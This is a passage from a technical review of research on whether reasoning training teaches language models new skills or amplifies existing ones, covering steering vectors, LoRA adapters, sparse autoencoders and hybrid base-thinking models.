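| 150M, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150M, TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1B, all three collections | Ordinary language least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Ordinary language |

The first case shows that reward can favor a less common format, as expected if its answers are correct more often. By that rule, TinyGSM should have been favored in the other two cases too. In the second case, the model ended up less accurate than in the first, which Zhao and colleagues consider a training failure. In the third, they suggest that the larger model was better able to learn to answer correctly in ordinary language. How quickly a format improves during training may therefore matter as much as how well it works at the start.

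If reflection behaves like these formats, its rate in a base model poorly predicts how reinforcement learning will change it. Training could make a rare but useful habit dominant, or it could favor something the model learns faster over a useful habit.

Reinforcement learning did more than make one format more common. It also improved a model that had seen only TinyGSM and so had no other format to switch from. After training on GSM8K's grade-school problems, one of the 1-billion-parameter models rose from 33.4% to 43.6% on the harder MATH500. The experiments support the view that reinforcement learning amplifies and refines patterns from pretraining. They don't test whether it can create a missing pattern, and they track formats rather than behaviors such as catching mistakes.

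### A theorem on learning to backtrack

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) studied backtracking in a setting simple enough for mathematical proofs. They represent reasoning as a search through a maze. The start leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. Each branch contains K "diamonds", which are pairs of points joined by L parallel edges.

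The model is much simpler than a language model. It chooses each move based only on its previous move, and it has no information about which leaf is the target, so it has to search. Pretraining has taught it which moves are possible, and it picks among them at random.

Suppose L is 5 and the model has reached a wrong leaf and turned back. When it has just crossed a diamond on the way back, it has six edges to choose from. One continues towards the fork and five lead back across the diamond towards the leaf, so the model continues its retreat only one time in six.

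Fine-tuning on shortest paths doesn't fix this, because those paths never enter a wrong branch and so contain no retreats. The model learns to go forward reliably, but its choices on the way back stay random. When it starts backing out of a wrong branch, it soon turns around and goes straight back to the leaf. To escape, it has to make the unlikely choice at every diamond on the way back.

Wei and Kim prove that the expected search time is then proportional to W × Lᴷ, which grows exponentially with branch length. Their formulas imply that with three diamonds of five edges, leaving one wrong branch takes about 1,580 moves on average, compared with seven for a model that always continued its retreat.

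In the reinforcement learning version, the model generates its own paths and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each move. Some of these paths enter wrong branches. If the model starts backing out of a wrong branch but turns forward again before leaving it, it takes longer to reach the target. Continuing the retreat gives a higher reward on average, so training makes it more likely, even though nobody demonstrates a retreat or marks individual moves as good or bad.

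Early in training, the signal can favor the wrong move. The model turns around so often that it may be heading back without having reached the leaf, in which case going forward again could be better. Once it goes forward reliably, a model that is heading back has already tried the leaf, so reward consistently favors retreat. Wei and Kim prove that all the desired moves eventually become nearly certain, which reduces the search time to the order of W × K. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 diamonds each, the average search fell to 900 moves.

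This proof needs the length penalty. A path ends only when it reaches the target, so every path earns the same reward of 1 for success, and only the number of moves distinguishes a good path from a bad one. Wei and Kim expect that a fixed limit on path length would also work, because slow searches would then fail, but they don't prove it.

They also prove that a base model can learn efficient backtracking by imitating the paths of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The decisive difference is therefore whether the training paths contain failures and recoveries. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) found the same in an experiment with Qwen3-0.6B. Their model had to cross a graph while seeing only the exits from its current position. Adding failed branches and the correct points of return to its fine-tuning data raised its success rate by 72.7 percentage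 points over fine-tuning on successful paths alone, without reinforcement learning. This helps explain why Claude's failed Countdown attempts worked so well as priming data.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the pretrained model already makes every backward move some of the time, and reward teaches it to make those moves consistently after a dead end. That supports the view that reinforcement learning improves the use of existing behaviors. But a leaf is an obvious dead end, so the model never has to discover that it has made a mistake. In mathematics, noticing the mistake is often the hard part, and the theorem doesn't cover how a model learns to do that.

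A second theorem, from *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need a length penalty. It concerns a one-layer transformer that has to find the end of a chain of links. With a reward for the final answer alone, the model learns to follow the chain link by link, provided that enough of the training problems start near the end of the chain. As those easy problems disappear, learning long chains becomes infeasible.

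Cai and colleagues saw this problem in practice with Sudoku. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct initially could not solve any test puzzles. When they applied reinforcement learning without priming, its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount it earned for correct formatting.

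## Internal representations before and after reasoning training

A base model's answers show how often it checks its work, but not what it represents internally. If its activations already distinguish the situations in which a thinking model backtracks, the base model may have less to learn from reasoning training.

### Finding a direction for a behavior

Llama-3.1-8B passes each token through 32 layers. Each layer takes a list of several thousand numbers for that token, adds to it, and passes the result to the next layer. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and most of the studies below take their activations from it.

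The most common recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. A researcher collects activations from positions in a text where a behavior occurs (D₊) and from positions where it doesn't (D₋), and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean activation in D₊ − mean activation in D₋

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Just before a model backtracks, its activations are (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Before ordinary sentences, they are (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average (1, 2). The difference between the averages is the direction v = (3, 0), so only the first number differs on average. Adding v to the activation (1, 3) gives (4, 3), which resembles the activations before backtracking. If the model backtracks more often when a researcher adds v as it writes, the direction affects backtracking and doesn't merely accompany it.

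The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets. If a model backtracks mainly on hard problems, v may partly represent difficulty.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, June 2025) applied this method to three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. GPT-4o labeled the sentences in 500 reasoning traces, and the team computed vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge. On 50 new tasks, the models backtracked more when the team added the backtracking vector and less when they subtracted it. The vectors came from the same thinking models they steered, so this result doesn't show what a base model contains.

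### A backtracking direction in Llama

A month later, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, computed backtracking vectors from a base model too. They used Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek had made from it by distillation. The procedure had four steps:

1. The distilled model wrote reasoning traces for 300 prompts.
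2. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
3. Both models read the same traces. The team recorded their activations at layer 10, from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking passage. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence, before any "wait".
4. For each model, the team subtracted the average activation across all the traces from the average in these windows.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. A value of 1 would mean that they point in the same direction and 0 that they are perpendicular, so 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. Two random vectors of this length would score close to 0. However, the distilled model started out as a copy of the base model, so its vectors for almost any property of a text would probably resemble the base model's. What happened when the team steered with the vectors is more informative:

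| Source of the vector | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | More backtracking | No backtracking |
| Distilled model | More backtracking, to a similar degree | No backtracking |

To check that the direction mattered, Ward and colleagues tried adding five other vectors to the distilled model's activations: the average activation, random noise, a scaled copy of the activation itself, and vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. But noise also made "wait" more common, and the text stayed coherent. The distilled model may therefore have a general tendency to reconsider when its activations are disturbed, which could account for some of the backtracking vector's effect.

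The vector might also have worked by directly boosting the word "wait". At the end of a language model, a matrix converts the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. The team multiplied the vectors by this matrix and looked at the scores for tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base model's layer-10 vector did not noticeably raise these scores, which rules out a direct boost to the word. Vectors from later layers did raise them, but were less effective for steering. Later layers must still turn the layer-10 signal into "wait", and the test doesn't show what the signal represents before then.

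The direction is also an unreliable detector of backtracking. It was active in much of the distilled model's ordinary text, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied a single thinking model and describe their result mainly as an existence proof.

### A shared signal without the behavior

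The experiment supports the claim that the base model already represents a signal that the distilled model uses to determine when to backtrack. The signal may represent uncertainty about the previous step or an upcoming change of direction in the text. It doesn't lead to backtracking in the base model, so distillation must have added or strengthened the link between the two.

This result doesn't fit well with the view that base models can already reason and only have to learn when to do so. In this experiment, the base model has part of the information about when to backtrack, but supplying more of it doesn't make the model backtrack. The failure of these two vectors doesn't show that the base model can't backtrack, because a vector optimized to change the model's output can have more effect.

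The team counted "wait" and "hmm" as backtracking, which may undercount it in the steered base model and overcount it in the distilled model. Liu and colleagues had found that Llama-3.1-8B often writes "think again", which this count would miss, so the steered base model might have backtracked using other phrases. In the distilled model, GPT-4o agreed that a sentence with "wait" was backtracking 63% of the time without steering, but only 48% under strong steering. The researchers read the sentences themselves and got a higher figure, about 83%, partly because GPT-4o had labeled some real backtracking as expressing uncertainty.

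Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained a crosscoder on Qwen models and their versions distilled from R1. A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with one list of features and gives each feature a separate strength in each model. Most of the 32,768 features were about equally strong in both, but some appeared almost only in the distilled model, including features for self-reflection and for verifying a calculation. The base models also had features that responded to "wait", but manipulating them did not produce more self-correction. Baek and Tegmark concluded that these features probably just represent the word.

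Removing features that were active at words such as "Wait" made the distilled model much less likely to write those words and hardly affected the base model. However, the removed features were all stronger in the distilled model, which biases the comparison towards that result.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder on the same two Llama models that Ward and colleagues used. They selected the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it. Both groups included many features shared with the base model and some that existed only after distillation. The team warns that this classification is imperfect, but a mixture would be expected if distillation created new mechanisms that use signals already present in the base model.

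Amplifying these features did not make the distilled model reason better. With several of the promoting features, it just produced strings of "wait wait wait". On 100 MATH500 problems, amplifying another promoting feature cut accuracy from 81% to 61%, while amplifying three suppressing features left it between 79% and 84%.

### Amplifying reflection in Qwen base models

*From Emergence to Control* reports more encouraging results for base models. Its base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reflected in 0.6% of its answers. The researchers, at Ohio State University, suspected that this was because its reasoning rarely reached a point that called for reflection. To test this, they took traces from the version distilled from R1, cut them off just before a reflection marker and had the base model continue. It then reflected in 18.6% of cases.

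So the base model can start a reflection when the preceding text prompts one. But the traces were written in R1's chatty style, with openings such as "Okay, so I need to", and that style alone may make "wait" a likely next word. The paper doesn't report the corresponding rate for places where the distilled model continued without reflecting, so the 18.6% rate is weak evidence about when the base model reflects.

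The team then compared activations at the last token before a reflection, often a full stop, with activations at the same kind of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. On a two-dimensional map, the two groups overlapped in the early layers of both models and formed separate clusters in the middle and last layers. The clear separation in the last layers is unsurprising, because activations there largely determine the next word, which in one group is "wait". The separation in the middle layers is better evidence that the base model represents the kind of context in which reflection occurs.

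From these two groups, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each layer. They did not simply add it to the activations, as Ward and colleagues did, but used this formula:

new h = h + α × v × ⟨h, v⟩

Here h is the activation, α sets the strength, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far h already points along v. With v = (3, 0) from the toy example and α = 0.1, the activation (1, 3) becomes (1.9, 3), while (−1, 3) becomes (−1.9, 3). The intervention therefore amplifies h's existing component along v, whether it is positive or negative. The base model's own activations determine when the intervention has an effect, whereas adding a constant vector shifts every token's activation the same way.

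The distilled models needed this change at only one layer, but the base models did best with moderate changes at several layers. The team also tried appending "wait" to short answers to force the model to continue.

| Model and test | Unchanged | "Wait" appended | Reflection amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 27.5% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
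| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 44.8% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 16.2% | 16.9% | 14.8% |

A 12-point gain on MATH500 without any training is large, and appending "wait" produced only a tenth of it. The 7-billion-parameter model's amplified answers were also about twice as long. One possible interpretation is that the base model had a useful ability to reflect that only needed strengthening.

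But the paper doesn't report how often the steered base models reflected, so the extra accuracy could have another source. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The unchanged 7B model scored 16.2% and the unchanged 1.5B model 5.7%, which suggests that many of their answers were unusable, perhaps because the models never stated a choice. If the mathematics answers had similar problems, the intervention may have helped the models finish their solutions and present the result properly. Liu and colleagues had already shown that changing the prompt can move the accuracy of Qwen base models by more than 12 points. Counting reflections and comparing the intervention with steering in random directions would help identify the source of the extra accuracy.

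The two steering studies don't contradict each other. They used different interventions, and one measured reflection markers in Llama while the other measured accuracy in Qwen.

### Training a very small part of the model

Instead of looking for a direction in a finished model, researchers can limit how much training is allowed to change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. In the smallest version, with rank 1, the addition consists of two vectors, a and b. For an input x it contributes

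b × ⟨a, x⟩

A rank-1 adapter adds the direction b to the output in proportion to how strongly the input contains the pattern that the vector a detects. It therefore works like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input at each token. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, it trains 10,000 numbers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would adjust 25 million.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained 448 such adapters throughout Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning traces from R1. They also fine-tuned all of the model's weights on the same traces. The share of the gap recovered is the adapters' gain divided by the gain from full fine-tuning:

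| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapters have less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model. Some had recognizable triggers, and one responded consistently to "Wait". Steering with individual adapter directions gave inconclusive results. Effects were visible only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model tended to backtrack a lot. Random noise had a similar effect on the distilled Llama model, so the backtracking may be a response to disturbance rather than to the particular direction.

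Ward and colleagues take the benchmark results to mean that small changes can elicit most of the new capabilities of a reasoning model. However, they started with an instruction-following model that already solved 83.4% of MATH500. The full fine-tune is also a modest standard of comparison, since DeepSeek's much larger distillation into a Qwen2.5 model of the same size reached 72.6% on AIME 2024. The adapters therefore recovered most of the gains from fine-tuning on 1,000 traces, which may be much smaller than the gains from a thinking model's full training.

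*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning. It trained rank-32 adapters on only 100 problems to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning. The adapters matched those models' accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K in all four pairs tested.

Some kinds of training can't be captured well by a low-rank weight change. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) covers models fine-tuned to carry out multi-step procedures in areas such as travel and insurance. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the best possible rank-128 approximation would capture only 42.5% of the weight change, by a measure based on squared size. The procedures were task-specific, so the model presumably had more to learn than a mathematically capable model does from R1's traces.

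### Why a small weight change can still teach a lot

Reinforcement learning often changes the weights very little, even when nothing restricts it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a change of about 0.001% of the weights' overall size after 200 steps on a 14-billion-parameter model. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's weights, but that figure depends on what counts as a change. In this model, no weight changed by more than 1% of the typical spread of the weights in its matrix.

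Small changes in token probabilities are weak evidence that the base model already had nearly everything it needed, partly because they can add up to large differences over a long answer. If a model begins a check after 0.1% of its sentences, about 10% of its 100-sentence answers will contain one. If training raises the rate to 1%, about 63% of them will.

A small fraction of a large model's parameters can also hold a lot of information. In a model with 32 billion parameters, 0.03% is almost ten million, which is ample room for a new procedure or for facts the model has never seen. For example, a tiny change to the weights could teach a model an invented password, and the small size of the change would not show that the model already knew it.

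Most of a model's weights serve its general knowledge of language and the world, which any reasoning skill would draw on, so even a new skill could be small relative to the whole model. The size of the change puts a loose upper limit on how much the model learned, but it doesn't show whether the model learned when to check or how to check. The adapters are an especially clear example because *a* can learn when to act while *b* learns what to do.

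### Following features through reinforcement learning

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tracked internal features during reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang et al., September 2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on math problems. The team used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, so they trained one dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints and kept it fixed.

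The changes were gradual and mostly confined to about ten features near the end of the model. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the starts of new steps and the markup around formulas. Those that weakened responded to the people, objects and units in a problem, and to connecting text.

This pattern suggests a change in presentation more than in reasoning, and the accuracy figures support this. Because the reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, the team measured both strict accuracy, which requires the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which counts a correct answer in any format. They also steered the starting model by adding the directions of the features that had grown stronger.

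| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues report that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. But in this run, most of that gain came from putting answers in the right place. Lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points during training, well within the margin of error.

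A second set of features behaved differently. The team chose them for their apparent connection with arithmetic reasoning, judged partly by how strong they were in the starting model's rare correct answers. Removing them from the trained model cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the starting model added at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning.

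The trained model kept these features active as it wrote, but they faded in the untrained model. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on a computation that the model has to sustain, which a fixed direction can't supply. The features existed before training, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning created them, but it does show that a model can contain the relevant features and still fall far short of the trained model's ability. Another 2,000 training steps also raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than the format.

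In October, Nagar and Tan (2026, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*) used GRPO to train instruction-following models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, a game simple enough to analyze completely. Before GRPO, the models found the best move in 0.4–8.0% of positions when forced to answer in the required format; afterward, they found it in 27–76%.

Nagar and Tan then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the board from the model's activations. Before reinforcement learning, probes already identified perfectly whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal. They were less accurate at detecting strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, and boards that are rotations or reflections of each other. These lower scores had room to rise, but after reinforcement learning they had changed by no more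 than 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Training did change how prominent each property was. In the middle layers, game progression came to dominate the representation and the player's turn became less prominent. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning neither added nor removed information about these concepts, and that the models improved by relying more on what was explicit in the prompt.

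With training, the models went from almost never finding the best move to finding it often, while the probes' scores stayed the same. A base model can therefore represent everything a researcher thinks to test for and still lack the ability in question. Similarly, in another test, the probes perfectly distinguished impossible boards from legal ones, but the trained models played on impossible boards as if they were legal.

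Both studies measured changes in the representations mainly at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Reflection, such as checking and backtracking, happens in the middle of an answer, so the studies could have missed any new features for it. The models were also small, and the main experiments included no pure base models.

### Evidence of new attention heads

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) makes the strongest claim that training builds new internal mechanisms. The team studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Training doesn't add heads, but it can give existing ones a new role. For each model, the team estimated how much every connection between components mattered for a task and kept the most important ones. They called a head "emergent" if it appeared in the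 trained model's resulting network but not in the original model's.

Distillation and reinforcement learning affected attention heads differently. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reasoning traces, many heads emerged, about half within 100 steps, and most remained. When they applied GRPO to the same model with problems from the same dataset, only a few heads emerged at a time, and they came and went as the reward fluctuated. Park and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on traces builds new pathways, while GRPO mostly makes better use of existing ones. But under GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct developed many more heads. The team suggests this happened because the model was weaker at mathematics and had more to learn.

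This fits the view that distillation teaches more new skills than reinforcement learning does, but the evidence that the new heads matter for reasoning is mixed. The team switched off 5 to 10 emergent heads at a time in two models distilled from R1:

| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
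| 7B | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |

The smaller model got worse on all four tests, though by only one problem on AIME 2024. The larger one improved on three of the four. If the emergent heads were essential to its reasoning, switching them off should have lowered its scores. In the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math model, switching off about ten emergent heads brought scores close to zero, but that may only mean the model stopped working properly. Switching off heads involved in trivia questions also reduced the distilled 1.5B model's scores to zero on every test.

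The method may also have found heads for something other than reasoning. The team identified them by contrasting how the two kinds of model begin an answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the". Heads found this way could be responsible for the conversational style of R1's traces and have little to do with catching mistakes. And about two-thirds of the original model's active heads were still active after distillation, even though distillation changed the models more than any other training method did.

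## A base model steered by a thinking model's timing

A base model's activations can contain signals related to reasoning that the model never uses well. A more demanding test is to steer a base model, as it writes, towards the kind of step it should take next, and see whether it then solves as many problems as a thinking model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues built such a system, which they call a hybrid model. The base model writes the text, while signals from a thinking model running alongside it determine when to steer and towards which kind of step.

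The paper appeared in October 2025 and changed substantially before its presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. In the July version, hybrids closed most of the accuracy gap when the thinking model was trained with zero-RL, but little when it was trained by distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

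### Sorting sentences by their function

Venhoff and colleagues first needed a list of the kinds of steps a thinking model takes. They derived their categories from each thinking model's activations using a very small sparse autoencoder, whereas Gandhi and colleagues had chosen four behaviors in advance.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a short list of scores, one for each feature, and sets all but the highest few to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild x from the scores that remain:

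scores = the k highest values of W₁ × (x − b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂ × scores + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimize the squared difference between x and the rebuilt x. Because the decoder can use only a few features at a time, each feature has to capture something that many activations share. Interpretability researchers usually allow thousands of features to pick up fine details. Venhoff and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 and settled on 5 to 15 for each thinking model, so their autoencoder works more like a way to sort sentences into groups.

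Each thinking model answered exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from physics to law, and the team averaged the model's activations over each sentence of its answers. In the October version, about 12,000 questions yielded 430,000 sentences, and each sentence could activate three features. A language model then named each group of sentences based on 200 examples from it. The groups for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B include "Numeric Calculation Steps", "Problem Decomposition" and "Recalling Legal Doctrines". The groups for the Llama-3.1-8B model that DeepSeek trained by distillation include "Self-Checking", with the example "Wait, hold on, is that correct?"

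The groups seem reasonably stable. When the team retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, 93.3% of its features had a close match in the other runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. For the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, 14 of the 15 group names matched a label written by a person. But the names describe only how the sentences read, so "That seems right" belongs to "Result Confirmation" even if the model has confirmed nothing.

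### Fitting one vector per category

Next, for each kind of step, the team looked for a direction in the base model that would produce it. They had the thinking model write solutions, then ran the base model on them to predict each next token. At most positions, both models predicted the same token. Where the predictions differed, the autoencoder assigned the position to the category most active in the thinking model.

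For each category, the team then optimized a single vector v. They added it to the base model's activation h at one layer and measured how likely the base model became to produce the thinking model's token:

new h = h + s × v

loss = −log(probability of the thinking model's token)

A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength s. The base model's own weights stay fixed. Suppose the thinking model would write "Next" at a point where the base model gives that word a probability of 5%. The loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If the vector raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to about 0.7. The team applied the vectors about 37% of the way through the model, so that most of the layers remained to turn the altered activation into a word.

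The team fitted these vectors directly to the output it wanted, so the vectors can do more than one computed as a difference of means. Ward, Lin and colleagues used a difference-of-means vector when they tried and failed to make base Llama backtrack.

The team fitted three sets of vectors for each pair of models and kept the set that worked best on separate problems with known answers. They didn't use the test sets to choose, so the choice shouldn't have inflated the results.

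### How the hybrid writes an answer

The hybrid produces its answer one token at a time:

1. Both models read the question and the text so far, and each predicts the next token.
2. If the predictions match, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they differ, the autoencoder finds the most active category in the thinking model.
4. The base model predicts again with that category's vector added, and the hybrid writes the result.

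Suppose the problem is to find the total cost of three $4 notebooks and a $5 pen, and the hybrid has written "3 × 4 = 12". The base model is about to give 12 as the answer, while the thinking model would go on calculating. The hybrid adds the vector for numeric calculation, and the base model might continue with "12 + 5 = 17". The base model does the addition itself, and the vector contains nothing about notebooks or pens, but the signal that the base model was stopping too early comes from the thinking model.

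The thinking model generates none of the hybrid's answer, unlike in token-substitution experiments, where a trained model's token replaces the base model's.

### Nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues tested the hybrids on GSM8K, MATH500 and another set of MATH problems that they kept out of training. They report the share of the gap that the hybrids recovered.

With Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B as the thinking model, the base model solved 69.5% of GSM8K problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%. The hybrid therefore recovered about 94% of the gap between the base and thinking models. On the harder MATH500, it recovered about 60%.

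| Thinking models | How developers trained them | Average share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Zero-RL | About 76% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | About 20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B and 32B | Distillation | About 15–20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | Almost nothing |

In the zero-RL pairs, the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The paper gives 11% as the average recovery for distillation, but this matches its detailed results only if QwQ-32B counts as distilled. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%, and both averages are very different from the zero-RL recovery.

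The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most informative because all three thinking models of that size started from Qwen2.5-32B. Differences between base models therefore can't explain why the zero-RL pair did much better than the other two.

The vectors also fitted the zero-RL models better, with a far lower final loss on held-out text than for the distilled models. The two results come from the same vectors, although Venhoff and colleagues present this one as a second, independent finding. If a vector moves the base model poorly towards the thinking model's next word, a hybrid that relies on it will probably do badly too.

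The share recovered is harder to interpret if the base model scored low for reasons other than poor reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B's score of 69.5% on GSM8K is surprisingly low, since the smaller Qwen2.5-14B solved 90.8% of the problems in the October version when simply asked to explain its reasoning step by step. The larger model can presumably do grade-school arithmetic at least as well, so some of its failures may have come from stopping early, rambling or presenting the answer badly. Part of the 26-point gain could then come from finishing solutions properly, much as a better prompt raised the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' Qwen models. The lower recovery on MATH500, where the problems are harder, fits this explanation.

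It can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled 32-billion-parameter pair presumably had the same easy points to gain, but its hybrid recovered little of the gap.

A small gap between the two models makes the share recovered sensitive to chance. In the October version, Qwen2.5-14B was 3.4 points behind its distilled counterpart on GSM8K. On 500 problems, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance, but it would change the share recovered by almost 30 percentage points. Averages of several such ratios are therefore less precise than they look.

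### Where the figure of 91% came from

In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues reported that a hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap while steering only 12% of tokens. Their conclusion was simpler and did not distinguish between training methods. They wrote that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms during pretraining, and that later training teaches them to use those mechanisms at the right time.

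The 91% came from a single pair, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, on MATH500. The base model solved 63.4% of the problems, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%. None of the October pairs used a model trained by zero-RL. Apart from QwQ, all the thinking models came from distillation, and the larger ones did well:

| Thinking model | Share recovered, October 2025 (MATH500) | Share recovered, July 2026 (average of three sets) |
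|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91% | About 20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1% | About 15–20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | About 15–20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.7% | Almost nothing |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.5% | Almost nothing |

The title stayed the same between the October and July versions, but the evidence for it changed completely. In October, the claim that reinforcement learning teaches models when to reason rested on distilled models and QwQ. In July, the method mostly failed on those models, and the support came from four Open-Reasoner-Zero models that the October version hadn't tested. The October conclusion also suggested that distillation mainly teaches smaller models when to use a strategy, while the July version says nearly the opposite.

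An earlier abstract by Venhoff and colleagues for the ICML version counted five models trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled ones, and reported much higher recovery for the five. The final version classes QwQ as "mixed", which leaves four models in each of the other groups. There is a good reason for the change, since QwQ's developers fine-tuned it on demonstrations before applying reinforcement learning. But it also raises the headline average for reinforcement learning from about 65% to about 76%.

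### How the thinking model helped choose words

A difference in method probably explains much of the drop between the two versions. In the October version, the hybrid tried each steering vector at several strengths and wrote whichever of the base model's resulting tokens the thinking model assigned the highest probability. Venhoff and colleagues added this step to keep the text in distribution for the thinking model, but it also let the thinking model choose among the base model's words.

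For Qwen2.5-32B, there were six strengths to choose from. For the smaller models, the team tried ten strengths and five settings for how far back in the text to apply the vector, for 50 combinations. An appendix also gives the smaller models' results with narrower settings. Qwen2.5-14B's hybrid scored 69.4% on MATH500 with the narrow settings and 75.4% with the wide ones, so the share recovered rose from 38.8% to 60.4%. Llama's hybrid went from 5.4 points below its base model to 1.8 points above it. The wide settings also included gentler steering, which may have helped by itself, but an obvious alternative explanation is that the thinking model had more words to choose from.

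The July version replaced this search with the small network that sets the strength. This makes the July results a cleaner test of what the base model can do, and the October figure of 91% hard to use as evidence.

### Taking the October hybrid apart

The October version includes ablations, in which the team removed or scrambled parts of its most successful hybrid to see what each contributed. Besides a vector for each category, this hybrid had a general vector fitted to the thinking model's text as a whole. The experiment used Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B and MATH500.

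| What steered the base model | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0% |
| The general vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| The general vector and random directions in place of the category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| The general vector and category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| The full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

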